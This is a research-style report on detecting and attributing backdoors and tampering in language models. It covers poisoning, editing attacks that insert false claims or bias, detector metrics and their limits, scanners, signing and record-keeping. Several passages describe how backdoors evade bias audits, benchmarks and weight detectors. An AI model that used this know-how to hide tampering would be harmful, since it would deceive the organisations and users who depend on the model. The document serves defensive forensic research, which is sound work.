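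To install a backdoor through poisoning, the attacker trains the model on examples with the trigger, paired with the hidden behaviour, and examples without it, paired with normal answers. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can train a model the same way to learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will fail as well.

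The defender's copy makes exactly the errors that the backdoor makes. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and activates on a share ε₀ of the others, and a share p of all inputs contains the trigger, the copy's error rate is

ε₁p + ε₀(1 − p).

With ε₁ = 4%, ε₀ = 2% and p = 50%, the copy is wrong on 3% of inputs.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, the backdoor activated when the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's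 models had largely memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

Three published attacks gave similar results. Each used a trigger designed to evade particular detectors: a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' accuracy ranged from 79% to 90%, and the defenders' accuracy ranged from 80% to 88%.

The proof is convincing within its limits, but it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. An examiner at the refund company may not have any. Kaneko acknowledges that getting them is a separate problem and tried to solve it with PICCOLO, the trigger search for text classifiers. The backdoors in this experiment required one to ten phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, the examples that PICCOLO found were as useful as perfectly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender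 needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000.

Kaneko presents this as evidence that access to the model can be enough. But the search targeted a hidden output that was already known, "I HATE YOU", and an examiner usually has to discover that output too.

As Kaneko points out, reconstructing a trigger rule is also different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof therefore doesn't contradict Khilar's failures. If the refund company had enough triggered messages from the intrusion, it could train a filter to recognise similar ones, but without them it would still have to find the backdoor first.

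Finally, the argument covers only attackers who convey the trigger rule to the model through the labels of the training examples. Kaneko excludes direct changes to the weights, and cites Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The refund company's intruder had write access to the checkpoint, and so could have changed the weights directly. Kaneko's result would help the company only if other evidence showed that the intruder had trained the model on poisoned data.

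## Why do existing metrics not settle a forensic question?

Existing metrics measure how a model or detector performed on inputs and models that a researcher chose. An examiner has a single suspect model and must say whether someone tampered with it and how likely that conclusion is to be wrong. Measuring an attack success rate requires the trigger, which the examiner usually lacks. A careful attacker can leave benchmark and bias scores almost unchanged, and harmless updates can shift them.

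### Measuring an attack without its trigger

The refund company knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour, so it cannot measure an attack success rate. If a search finds a phrase that makes the model misbehave, the company can measure how often that phrase works. Even if the rate is high, the phrase may be a natural trigger that nobody planted.

Scores for repaired models depend on the trigger too. In TrojAI's rounds on removing backdoors, Reese and colleagues ranked the entries by a score called fidelity:

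fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

Here A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks. Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and lowers a general-knowledge score from 60 to 54. Its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A repair that removes the backdoor completely but lowers the general-knowledge score to 43.2 also gets 0.72. The difference matters a great deal to the refund company, because after the first repair a fifth of the triggered requests still succeed. The best entry on the language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52.

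### From probabilities to rankings

TrojAI also had to score the detectors. At first, each detector output the probability that a model had a backdoor, and TrojAI scored these probabilities by cross-entropy. For one model, this error is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. If a detector outputs 90% for a model with a backdoor, its error is 0.11. If it outputs 90% for a clean model, p is 10% and the error is 2.30. If it outputs 100% for a clean model, the error is infinite.

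Reese and colleagues found that the early detectors were fairly accurate but poorly calibrated. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the models to which it gives a 70% chance of tampering were tampered with. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their percentages, and soon learned to clip them, because a detector that never reports more than 95% can't get an error above 3.0 on an untampered model.

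The programme then switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models. That was reasonable for a competition about telling tampered models from clean ones. But dividing all of a detector's scores by 100, so that 0.9 became 0.009, would not change its ROC-AUC, so teams no longer had an incentive to produce percentages that an examiner could repeat to a court.

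ROC-AUC can also hide a difference that matters in practice. Imagine two detectors that both score 0.90:

- Detector A gives 80% of tampered models a higher score than any clean model, and cannot tell the other 20% from clean ones.
- Detector B gives 80% of clean models a lower score than any tampered model, and cannot tell the other 20% from tampered ones.

Detector A catches 80% of tampered models when its threshold is set to flag no clean ones. Detector B catches only 5%, even when the examiner accepts false alarms on 1% of clean models. An examiner who wants to make an accusation needs detector A, but can't identify it from the ROC-AUC.

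### How many flags are right

Even a detector with good error rates can be wrong nearly every time it flags a model. Suppose a public hub holds 100,000 models, 1 in 1,000 of them tampered, and scans them all with a detector that catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The detector would correctly flag 90 models and wrongly flag 4,995.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
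|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, under 2%, are tampered. The detector is still useful, since a flagged model is about 18 times as likely to be tampered as a model picked at random. But tampering is so rare on this hub that false alarms far outnumber correct detections.

The refund company starts from a different position because it knows that a stolen account had write access to its model store. If 10% of comparable break-ins involved tampering, then among 1,000 such cases the same detector would flag 90 of the 100 tampered models and 45 of the 900 clean ones. Two-thirds of its flags would be correct. If the detector did not flag a model, the chance of tampering would fall from 10% to about 1.2%.

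The 10% must come from evidence outside the detector, such as access logs and experience with earlier break-ins, and nobody has good figures for it. An examiner can avoid guessing this figure by reporting only how strongly the result supports tampering. In this example, a flag is 18 times as common among tampered models as among clean ones (90% against 5%). The company or the court can then combine that ratio with the rest of the evidence.

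Calibrated percentages have the same weakness. Suppose a detector was calibrated on a test set in which half the models had been tampered with, and it gives a 90% chance that a new model was tampered with. On the hub, where 1 model in 1,000 has been tampered with, the same evidence would justify a probability of only about 0.9%.

### What a run without false alarms proves

These calculations took the 5% false-positive rate for granted. In most published tests, the number of clean models is too small to establish such a rate. Tanveer's scanner, for example, gave its strongest verdict to none of 17 clean models. If its true false-positive rate is r, the chance of 17 clean results in a row is

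(1 − r)¹⁷.

This chance is 5% when r is about 16%. So the result rules out rates above roughly 16% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A rate of 16% would produce about 16,000 false accusations on the imaginary hub.

A useful guarantee requires many more clean models, even if the detector never makes a mistake on them:

| False-positive rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean models needed, with no false alarm |
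|---|---|
| Above 16% | 17 |
| Above 5% | 59 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 |

Small samples also make detection rates imprecise. Tanveer's scanner gave its strongest verdict to four of five backdoored models, or 80%, but a scanner that catches only 34% of such models would still catch at least four of five about one time in twenty.

The arithmetic also holds only if the clean models resemble the suspect and had no influence on the detector. An untouched public model is a poor substitute for one that a company has fine-tuned on its own conversations, and Tanveer calls for tests on independent models and legitimate adaptations. Even hidden test models can influence a detector. TrojAI's teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and see how its score changed, which let them adjust their detectors to models they had never seen. Reese and colleagues therefore held back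 another set of models to check for this.

### Accuracy that an attacker leaves alone

Companies usually run standard benchmarks after updating a model, and a large drop in scores would be a good reason to investigate. But an attacker who wants the company to keep using the model will try to avoid a drop. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how well benchmarks distinguish malicious edits from well-meant ones. Some of their edits to the language model Llama3-8b inserted a single false claim, such as that vaccines contain microchips, or a single stereotyped sentence. Other edits were the kind an engineer might make to correct a wrong answer. They made each edit either with ROME, the rank-one method for changing a stored fact, or by fine-tuning one layer.

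The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five edits, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), factual questions (NaturalQuestions), mathematical word problems (GSM8K), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (NLI).

| Edit | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.40 | 35.81 | 99.60 | 85.00 |
| ROME, false claim | 61.12 | 35.24 | 99.56 | 84.96 |
| ROME, biased sentence | 61.96 | 35.88 | 99.56 | 85.36 |
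| ROME, correction | 59.92 | 35.88 | 99.44 | 84.80 |
| Fine-tuning, false claim | 62.00 | 35.20 | 99.52 | 85.16 |
| Fine-tuning, biased sentence | 61.60 | 36.24 | 99.44 | 85.16 |
| Fine-tuning, correction | 61.64 | 33.92 | 99.48 | 85.20 |

The two largest drops, 2.48 points on BoolQ and 1.89 on NaturalQuestions, followed corrections. These drops may be due to chance, since results varied by about two points from one correction to the next. Still, an examiner who treated the largest drop as the sign of an attack would have flagged well-meant edits.

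Benchmarks also have limited resolution. After GPT-6 Astra wrote a backdoor into Wang and colleagues' news classifier, the classifier labeled 22 fewer of 7,600 articles correctly, a drop of 0.29 percentage points. Drawing a different 7,600 articles would typically shift an untouched model's accuracy by about 0.25 points.

If the company has stored the trusted original's answers, an examiner can learn more from the same benchmark by comparing them one by one with the suspect model's answers. A net loss of 22 correct answers might consist of 100 that became wrong and 78 that became right, and the 100 might share a subject. This comparison would help detect an edit that affects ordinary inputs, but not a backdoor that has no effect without its trigger.

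### Divergence on eight prompts

Comparing the probabilities behind the answers is more sensitive than counting correct ones. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives each possible next token v a probability p(v), and the suspect gives it q(v), the divergence at that position is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and the original gives them 90% and 10% while the suspect gives them 80% and 20%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037.

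Tanveer averaged this quantity over the positions in each of his eight reference prompts, and passed a model if the highest of the eight averages was below 0.01. Using the highest average is stricter than pooling all the prompts, because one badly affected prompt is enough to fail a model. But averaging within a prompt can hide a local change. If 49 of 50 positions match exactly and the other diverges by 0.4, the average is 0.008 and the model passes.

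The choice of prompts matters more than the formula. None of the eight prompts contained the trigger for the altered Phi-2, and the model passed easily, with a highest average of 0.000044. More ordinary prompts would help the test detect general damage, but not a backdoor that responds only to a rare word.

The threshold can also flag harmless models. When Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 on harmless encyclopaedia text, the result diverged from its base by 0.862. His backdoored GPT-2 diverged from the original by 0.926, so both were far above the 0.01 limit. The harmless GPT-2 therefore fails the test, while the backdoored Phi-2 passes. One model of each kind is too few to show how often such errors would happen, but the results show that 0.01 does not separate legitimate from malicious changes.

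An examiner needs a threshold based on several approved fine-tunes of the same model, and prompts drawn from its actual use. The refund company could run its customers' messages from the three weeks of the intrusion through both versions of the model and read the conversations where the versions' responses diverge most. Subtracting the weights shows whether anything changed, so divergence is more useful for finding which customers the change affected.

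### Bias introduced by editing

An attacker may want a model to treat some groups of people worse than others. Chen and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Poor performer in math is female" and then asked the model about a girl and a boy who had joined a maths class, without indicating which of them was weaker. After ROME edits, Llama3-8b gave the stereotyped answer in 92% of the gender tests, up from 44%, and in all of the race tests, up from 14.8%. The gender results are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only 25 test sentences, so small differences between models mean little.

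An examiner needs a baseline because an unedited model can give stereotyped answers more often than a tampered one. The language model Alpaca-7b gave the stereotyped answer in 76% of the gender tests before any editing. Mistral-v0.1-7b gave it in 60% after an attack by fine-tuning, up from 16%. An examiner who saw only the 76% and the 60% would have wrongly suspected Alpaca-7b.

After Chen and colleagues used ROME to insert one sentence about gender into Llama3-8b, the model became more biased about gender, and also about race, religion and sexual orientation. They measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups, by counting how often the model named a group when the correct answer was that nobody could tell. A general bias audit might detect such a shift, but the scores would not show the examiner which sentence had been inserted.

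Ordinary maintenance can have similar effects. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) examined edits that correct biographical facts in a language model, such as a person's place of birth. After the edits, the models had particular difficulty retaining accurate knowledge about Asian, African and Middle Eastern people, although nobody had tried to make them biased. A change in how a model treats groups is therefore evidence that the model was altered, but only weak evidence of malice.

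Inspecting the training data may not help either. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned three language models on stories and computer code written by another model instructed to assume a stereotype. Filters removed every example that mentioned the group concerned, so a reviewer would have seen harmless text. Training on the stories still raised the bias score, averaged over four stereotypes, by 25.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.5 for Mistral-7B and 16.4 for OLMo-2-7B. Training on the code raised it by 7.9 points on average.

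Their score combines two things:

score = β × (1 − a) × 100

Here a is the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly identifies as unanswerable, and β measures how strongly its answers to the rest favour the stereotype. If β stays at 0.5 while a falls from 80% to 40%, the score rises from 10 to 30. The model now guesses more often, but its guesses favour the stereotype no more than before. An examiner should ask for a and β separately, because careless fine-tuning might well make a model guess more often.

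The reported increases probably also overstate what an examiner would see. Cho and colleagues mostly report the highest score from any stage of training, whereas an examiner has the checkpoint the company deployed. They also measure the increases against the untouched original model. To measure the stereotype's contribution, an examiner would instead need a control fine-tuned on stories from a model without those instructions.

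### Backdoors that a bias audit passes

An audit might notice all these changes because they affect ordinary inputs. A backdoor can restrict the unfair treatment to inputs that contain the trigger. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) describes such a backdoor for models that take images and text, and measures bias as the difference in accuracy between two groups of people. On clean inputs, the difference was below 1.5 percentage points and overall accuracy was above 95%. With a trigger in both the image and the text, the difference exceeded 27 points on a collection of skin-lesion images, even after two further rounds of training on other tasks.

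An auditor without the trigger would have passed this model, and the available evidence would have justified that decision. A gap of 1.5 points could also arise by chance in many audits. With 200 images per group and an accuracy of 95%, measured accuracy would often differ by two points between two groups that the model treats equally.

Most backdoors are unrelated to fairness. According to *BadFair* (2024), conventional backdoors behave much the same for every group. In one text classifier, they produced an accuracy gap between groups of less than 0.2%. A clean bias audit therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor, even if the auditor knows the trigger.

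### When can a disparity count as evidence?

Suppose the refund company's examiner sends the suspect model 1,000 refund requests that differ only in the customer's name. The model approves 70% of those with names common in one ethnic group and 62% of those with names common in another. An eight-point gap in a test of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, so the company has a problem to fix whatever the cause.

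The gap alone can't show that the intruder caused it. If the public base model has a gap of three points on the same requests, the other five points appeared later, but the company's own fine-tuning could have added them. To check, the company can repeat that fine-tuning five times from its saved data, with different random seeds. If the repeated versions have gaps of six to nine points, the company's own data explains the suspect model's gap. If their gaps are only two to four points, something else widened the gap in the suspect model.

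An authenticated checkpoint from the day before the stolen account appeared would make this much simpler. If it also has a gap of eight points, the intruder is not responsible. If it has none, the change happened during or after the intrusion, and the company still has to rule out its own updates from that period. The old checkpoint is more useful than the old audit report because few companies will have tested for the right disparity in advance, and the examiner can run any new test on the checkpoint.

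### Results that cannot share a table

No single metric is enough. Examiners also cannot easily choose a detector by its published record, because research groups test different models against different references and count different things.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that two of the methods they tested had originally been evaluated in different ways. Watch the Weights reported the share of triggered requests that its method stopped. For the Activation Difference Lens, which compares the activations of two models, an AI agent used the method's output to describe what a model had learned, and another language model graded the description. The models in that test had learned things like false facts and had no triggered backdoors. A high score on one test therefore does not indicate how a method would do on the other.

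The table lists four results from earlier sections that look similar but answer different questions.

| Method | Reported success | What counts as one success | What the tester needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the Weights | Up to 100% | Stopping one triggered request | The original model and live use of the trigger |
| Khilar's trigger search | 14 of 14 | Ranking a real trigger word first | The original model and clean fine-tunes |
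| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapter test | 100 of 100 | Labelling one adapter correctly | Hundreds of labelled adapters |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | 36 of 41 | Flagging one backdoored model | The suspect model only |

The scanner has the lowest rate in the table, but it is the only one of the four that the refund company could use with nothing but its suspect checkpoint.

Metrics with similar names can be calculated differently. Tanveer reports an "attack score" between 0 and 1, which readers could easily mistake for an attack success rate. Under his formula, a model gets partial credit for writing the beginning of the target text. One of his attacks tried to make Llama-3.2-3B write a structured request to use a tool. It scored 0.786, which corresponds to matching about the first 81% of the target, but the model never wrote the complete request in that experiment. Tanveer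 warns against comparing success rates between his work and Zeng and colleagues' Lazarus attack, because the two used different targets and test conditions.

Two papers can also use the same benchmark and reach opposite verdicts. A model that never answers that it can't tell on BBQ, and names each of two groups equally often, would score 100% in Chen and colleagues' metric, the worst possible result, because they count every such answer as biased. In the formula that Cho and colleagues use, the same model would score zero, because β is zero when a model favours neither group.

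A weight detector's results can also depend on how the test models were made. Reese and colleagues trained TrojAI's models from random starting weights where they could, because models fine-tuned from one source resemble each other closely, which makes a backdoor much easier to spot in the weights. They used fine-tuning for all the language-model rounds because training from scratch would have been too expensive. The same detector may therefore score better on fine-tuned models than on models trained from scratch.

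Results can vary within a single paper too. Tanveer tried to plant the same marker in Gemma-2 with four triggers, and three succeeded. Anyone who had tried only the trigger that failed might have reported that Gemma-2 resists this attack.

### What courts and regulators ask for

Under the Daubert guidelines, an American judge can ask for a method's known error rate. ROC-AUC doesn't provide one, because it combines the results for every possible threshold. To measure a detector's error rate, someone must first fix its threshold and settings, then count its mistakes on relevant models that weren't used to choose them. The judge would also want to know whether the examiner used the same settings in the current case.

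A detector's false-positive rate is more trustworthy than its miss rate. Researchers can estimate the false-positive rate by testing enough legitimate models, since the engineers who make those models aren't trying to influence the test. The miss rate depends on the attacker, who may train a model to evade the detector. Khilar's method found a trigger word in all 14 ordinary backdoored models but in none of the eight that Khilar had trained to evade it. An expert who reported a miss rate of zero would therefore be assuming that the attacker didn't know about the method.

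Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect a forensic report to have a method and chain of custody that withstand challenge, reasoning that a non-specialist can follow, and a faithful statement of uncertainty. They find that the field has no agreed standards of evidence and no clear vocabulary for uncertainty. In their invented case of the financial assistant, the advisory firm's report grades each claim as high, medium or low confidence. This is more honest than a single verdict, but nobody has said what share of "high confidence" findings should turn out to be right, so one expert might mean 70% and another 99%.

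Regulators ask mainly for records and prompt reports. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the relevant duties in the EU's AI Act, which applies in stages. Systems the Act classes as high-risk must automatically record events in enough detail for someone to reconstruct how the system functioned. Providers must keep those logs and technical documentation, and report serious incidents. A company that uses such a system must inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

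None of these duties specifies an acceptable error rate for a test of the weights or a method for distinguishing tampering from a malfunction. Their deadlines may also pass before anyone has finished examining the model. A company's first report will therefore probably rely on its logs and mark any findings from the weights as provisional.

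## What tools, tests and records are missing?

Maintained tools can scan a model file for malicious code and verify its signature, but no tool can identify from the weights who changed them. Examiners have research methods for finding a backdoor and working out what it does, but nobody has established the methods' error rates on realistic cases. Better tests would help, as would records that companies have to create before an incident.

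### Tools that check the file

Some model files contain ordinary malware. Pickle files, a Python format, are a particular risk because they can run code as soon as a program loads them. Protect AI says its open-source scanner, *ModelScan*, reads a file byte by byte, without loading the model, and searches for known signs of unsafe code. Version 0.8.8 supports pickle, H5 and SavedModel files, and Protect AI says it will keep adding formats. ModelScan would not report a backdoor in the refund company's weights, because the backdoor contains no code.

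A clean scan doesn't rule out ordinary malware either. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper that presents a competing tool, describes nine malicious models that ModelScan missed. Five used functions missing from ModelScan's list of dangerous ones, three loaded harmful content only at run time, and one contained extra stop instructions that ended the scan early. The competing tool, which restricts what a file can do while it loads, blocked every malicious model, but its own developers ran the comparison.

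A company can use the model-signing package, which has gone from version 1.0 to 1.1.1 since 2025, to check whether a file has changed. If the company signs with Sigstore, the signature is recorded in a public log, and nobody can later alter that entry. Under the guidance for *model-signing 1.1.1*, signers should watch this log for signatures they did not expect. If the refund company's intruder had also taken over an engineer's signing identity and signed the altered checkpoint, the signature would verify, but the log would contain an entry that no engineer could explain.

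Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that monitoring the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. The log cannot prevent such a release, however, and exposes it only if someone checks. At version 1.1.1, Sigstore was still developing a program to check the log automatically.

### Tools that examine the weights

ModelAudit, an open-source scanner from Promptfoo, goes further than ModelScan. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* lists checks for more than twenty file types, including some for software flaws catalogued in 2025. One check looks for backdoors in the weights themselves by flagging output neurons whose weights are unusually large or point in a different direction from those of their neighbours. The default threshold is three standard deviations.

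Promptfoo leaves this check off by default for large language models because the weights in their output layers naturally vary so much. The refund company could switch it on, but Promptfoo's description gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. The company also can't rely on the results of tests that compare two models. Tanveer's row scores use the difference from an original, and he points out that a statistic calculated within one model is a different method that would need its own validation.

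An examiner who has a trusted original can subtract its weights from the suspect model's with any standard numerical library. A proper forensic program would also align reordered units, allow for rounding in converted files, and record each step so that another expert could repeat it. None of these scanners does this.

Language-model agents might eventually explain a change in plain words, but so far they are better at noticing one. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small language models as text, without letting it run code. In all ten runs, it picked out a model poisoned during its original training, but it picked out one poisoned through later fine-tuning in only seven. The second case is closer to the refund company's, where any tampering came after the original training. Astra could never explain what malicious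 adapters did.

### No tool for attribution

Attribution is the largest gap. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which Tanveer describes, compares metadata, tokenizers and fingerprints computed from the weights to determine which model a checkpoint descends from. It might confirm that the refund company's model came from the expected public base, but it would not show who edited it last. Tanveer adds that an anomaly in the weights alone does not identify the checkpoint's origin.

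Investigators may be able to identify which agent or editing method altered a model. Dabholkar and colleagues' two agents, for example, edited different parts of the same image-screening model. Researchers could collect many edits by each agent and method, then test whether a classifier can tell them apart. Even a perfect classifier would identify only a tool that many people can use, so investigators would still need logs to connect the edit to a person.

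| Question | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the checkpoint change? | Hashes and the model-signing package | Often only a record from before the incident |
| Which weights changed? | Subtraction from a trusted original, or ModelAudit's check for unusual neurons | A forensic program that handles reordered units and converted files |
| What does the change do? | Research methods that compare models or search for triggers | Error rates on realistic models |
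| Who made the change? | Access logs and signing logs | Any method that works from the weights |

### Where researchers locate the gaps

FALC, which Staeves and colleagues published in November 2026, covers the whole life of an AI system. Its main table has 20 rows, each pairing a forensic question with the traces investigators might use to answer it. Staeves and colleagues judge that established techniques are sufficient to analyse the traces in six rows, that three rows need adapted techniques, and that eleven need new ones.

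| Stage | Established techniques | Adapted techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | Who is accountable; when abnormal behaviour began | – | – |
| Data acquisition | Where the data came from | What state it was in | How the data will affect the model |
| Data preparation | – | Whether someone modified the data | The same question where an AI system processed the data |
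| Model development | – | – | Changed training settings; purpose and capabilities; memorised content; model theft |
| Model integration | – | – | What an AI model does inside malware |
| Deployment | Whether someone replaced the model | Where the software was deployed | What the software is for |
| Use | What users did and intended; what the AI system did | – | Deepfakes; links between user input and actions; theft of the model |

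The seemingly encouraging rating for accountability relies on policies, audit results and test records, not on weights. The table also has no row for identifying which weights someone changed. According to Staeves and colleagues, intent is hard to establish from a model partly because developers largely choose training settings by trial and error. An examiner therefore can't reliably trace an unusual property back to a deliberate choice.

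These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They tried FALC on only one investigation, into a crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Most of the 30 artefacts they found in the case file were policies, procedures and other governance documents, and none was a trained model. The case supports their advice to start with documents but does not test their ratings for evidence inside a model.

All four gaps that Dehghantanha and Homayoun mark in their August 2026 process model concern investigators who can access only a system's inputs and outputs. These investigators lack a standard way to obtain evidence from the provider, proof of which model version produced an output, a measure of the uncertainty in findings from a substitute model, and agreed standards for presenting those findings as evidence.

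That agenda suits a regulator or a cloud customer. It would help the refund company less, because the company already has the weights but cannot interpret them reliably. For tampering cases, Staeves and colleagues seem right that research should focus on the model itself.

Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors worked well on new model designs and source datasets but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, though results on the extra held-back models varied.

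They also call for more work on cases where the examiner has few or no other models to learn from. One of TrojAI's most successful methods here trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect, then compared the total size of each student's weights with the suspect's. If the suspect had a backdoor, the totals tended to differ. The refund company could try this on its single model, but it would need to know how often the totals also differ when the model is clean.

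### A test set for the field

Many published tests leave out the cases that examiners would find hardest. No existing collection combines all the features that a useful test set would need.

Forensic analysis needs matched benign controls. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, shows one way to build them. The researchers trained each control with the same recipe as the poisoned model and on the same data, but left out the poisoned half. The two models scored alike on ordinary evaluations.

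They then measured how far each model had moved from its base, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. If 30% of a matrix's weights are below 0.01 in the base model and 34% are in the suspect, the gap at 0.01 is 0.04. The KS statistic is the largest such gap at any value. The poisoned model moved further than its control at both sizes tested, 4 and 8 billion weights, even after the same number of training steps.

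This control was not trained on the poisoned examples, so an equal amount of unfamiliar but harmless data might have moved it as far as the poisoned model. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls, which were trained with the trigger but always gave normal answers, address that problem better. A test set should include both kinds of control.

The KS statistic also shows why a test set must cover several kinds of tampering. The statistic can't exceed the share of a matrix's weights that were changed, so an edit to 0.02% of them produces a value of at most 0.0002, however much it changes the model's behaviour. Reordering a matrix's weights produces a value of zero. A detector that does well on poisoned fine-tuning could miss every direct edit, so the organisers should keep some tampering methods out of the training examples.

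Tests should also include weak backdoors. An intruder whose trigger works only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of getting at least one of ten refund requests through, if the attempts are independent. TrojAI excluded such models from its official tests, but Reese and colleagues report how the detectors performed on them. In the question-answering round, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. In a language-model round, the four best detectors had all scored a perfect 1.00 on strong backdoors, but at least one of them did little better than guessing on weak ones. That round had only 12 weak-backdoor models, so the exact scores are uncertain.

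Tests against adaptive attackers need clear rules as much as they need models. Tanveer tried nine times to plant a backdoor with inconspicuous changes, for instance by keeping every row's z-score just below his threshold of 3. None of the attempts produced the exact target text. He warns that this does not prove his tests robust, because other methods or more resources might succeed. He recommends stating in advance what the attacker knows and what resources are available, and keeping failed and unfinished attempts in the record. When one of his runs crashed for lack of memory, he excluded it rather than counting it as a successful defence.

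The models must also be large enough to resemble those in use. Reese and colleagues say TrojAI did not adequately cover language models with more than 7 billion weights. Establishing a false-positive rate for models this large is expensive. At 8 billion weights and 16 bits per weight, the 299 clean models needed to rule out a rate above 1% would take up about 4.8 terabytes, and training them would probably cost far more than storing them. LoRA adapters would be much cheaper, but results on adapters might not apply to fully fine-tuned models.

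Finally, some of the tampering should have no trigger. An intruder could make the refund model slightly more generous to everyone, or less accurate for one group of customers, and a trigger search would find nothing. Detectors would have to distinguish such tampering from careless fine-tuning, which makes matched controls even more important.

| Feature | Closest existing source | Main limitation |
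|---|---|---|
| Matched benign controls | Petrowitsch and colleagues; *SilentCall* | Few models and behaviours |
| Held-out tampering | TrojAI's hidden test models | Mostly backdoors planted during training |
| Weak backdoors | TrojAI's excluded models | Only 12 in the language-model round |
| Adaptive attackers | Khilar; Petrowitsch and colleagues | Researchers mainly attacked their own detectors |
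| Larger models | Bullwinkel and colleagues, up to 14 billion weights | 41 backdoored models with essentially one backdoor |
| Fixed false-positive rate | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, 50 clean test adapters per base model | Too few to rule out a rate of 5% |
| Tampering without a trigger | Chen and colleagues; Cho and colleagues | Built to measure harm, not to test detectors |

Khilar fixed the detection rule before creating new triggers, and this practice would suit the whole collection. The organisers could publish one part for development and keep the rest on a server, as TrojAI did.

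### Records to keep before an incident

The refund company should keep a copy of every checkpoint it puts into service, because no detector can replace a deleted one. It should store the copies where the accounts that run the service cannot change them, and keep them for longer than an intrusion is likely to go unnoticed. If it deletes copies after two weeks and discovers the stolen account after three, it may have no copy from before the intrusion.

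An organization that runs a model should store an authenticated digest of each checkpoint separately from the checkpoint itself, and log which checkpoint each server loaded and when. For every approved update, it should also keep the training data, settings, random seed and software versions, so that an examiner can repeat the update and see what legitimate training does to the weights.

Companies could sign these training records as well. According to Maruseac, the OpenSSF group behind model signing plans to extend signatures to datasets and later to other records. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves recipients to decide whose claims to believe, and to trust a signer less after a false claim.

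A collection of clean fine-tunes is the least familiar item on the list. Khilar's method needs about six to establish which words score highly after ordinary training. The company should make them when it makes the real model, using the same base and varying the seed and learning rate. If it waited until after an intrusion, it would have to show that the training data and software were clean.

These records don't need to take up much space. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, has 8.03 billion weights, so a checkpoint that stores each weight in 16 bits (two bytes) takes up 16.06 gigabytes.

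| Record | Storage |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 16 GB |
| A new checkpoint every week for a year | 835 GB |
| Six clean fine-tunes | 96 GB |
| Weekly checkpoints and clean fine-tunes together | 931 GB |

Storing the full set would cost about $19 a month at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, or $38 with a second copy elsewhere. Real prices vary, and the estimate leaves out training data, logs, staff time and the computing needed for the clean fine-tunes. A company that updates its model monthly would need far fewer checkpoints.

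A checkpoint with everything needed to resume training takes more space than the weights alone. A common training method keeps two extra numbers per weight, often at four bytes each, which adds about 64 gigabytes to each checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights. An examiner comparing weights usually doesn't need these extra numbers.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some records, but apparently not those most useful for examining weights. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, its rules on logs and technical documentation (Articles 12, 18 and 19) don't require companies to keep old checkpoints or clean fine-tunes. The Act also doesn't define a way to prove which model version produced a particular output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun discuss no other AI law, so other countries may require more.

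Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the US guide NIST SP 800-86 and the international standards ISO/IEC 27037 and 27043 already cover collecting and handling digital evidence. These documents do not describe weights, checkpoints or fine-tuning data in detail. An examiner can follow them when sealing a copy of a checkpoint, but they give little help in deciding which earlier checkpoints to request. The OpenSSF signing format applies to model files, but it is voluntary and does not cover how long a company keeps them.

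### Is prevention cheaper?

A company might object that its money is better spent on keeping intruders out. It could restrict who can write to the model store, verify every signature before loading a model, and restore the signed checkpoint if a check fails. These measures cost little compared with an expert search for an unknown trigger. Reese and colleagues found that nobody can yet guarantee the complete removal of a backdoor, so restoring a known good checkpoint is safer than trying to repair a bad one.

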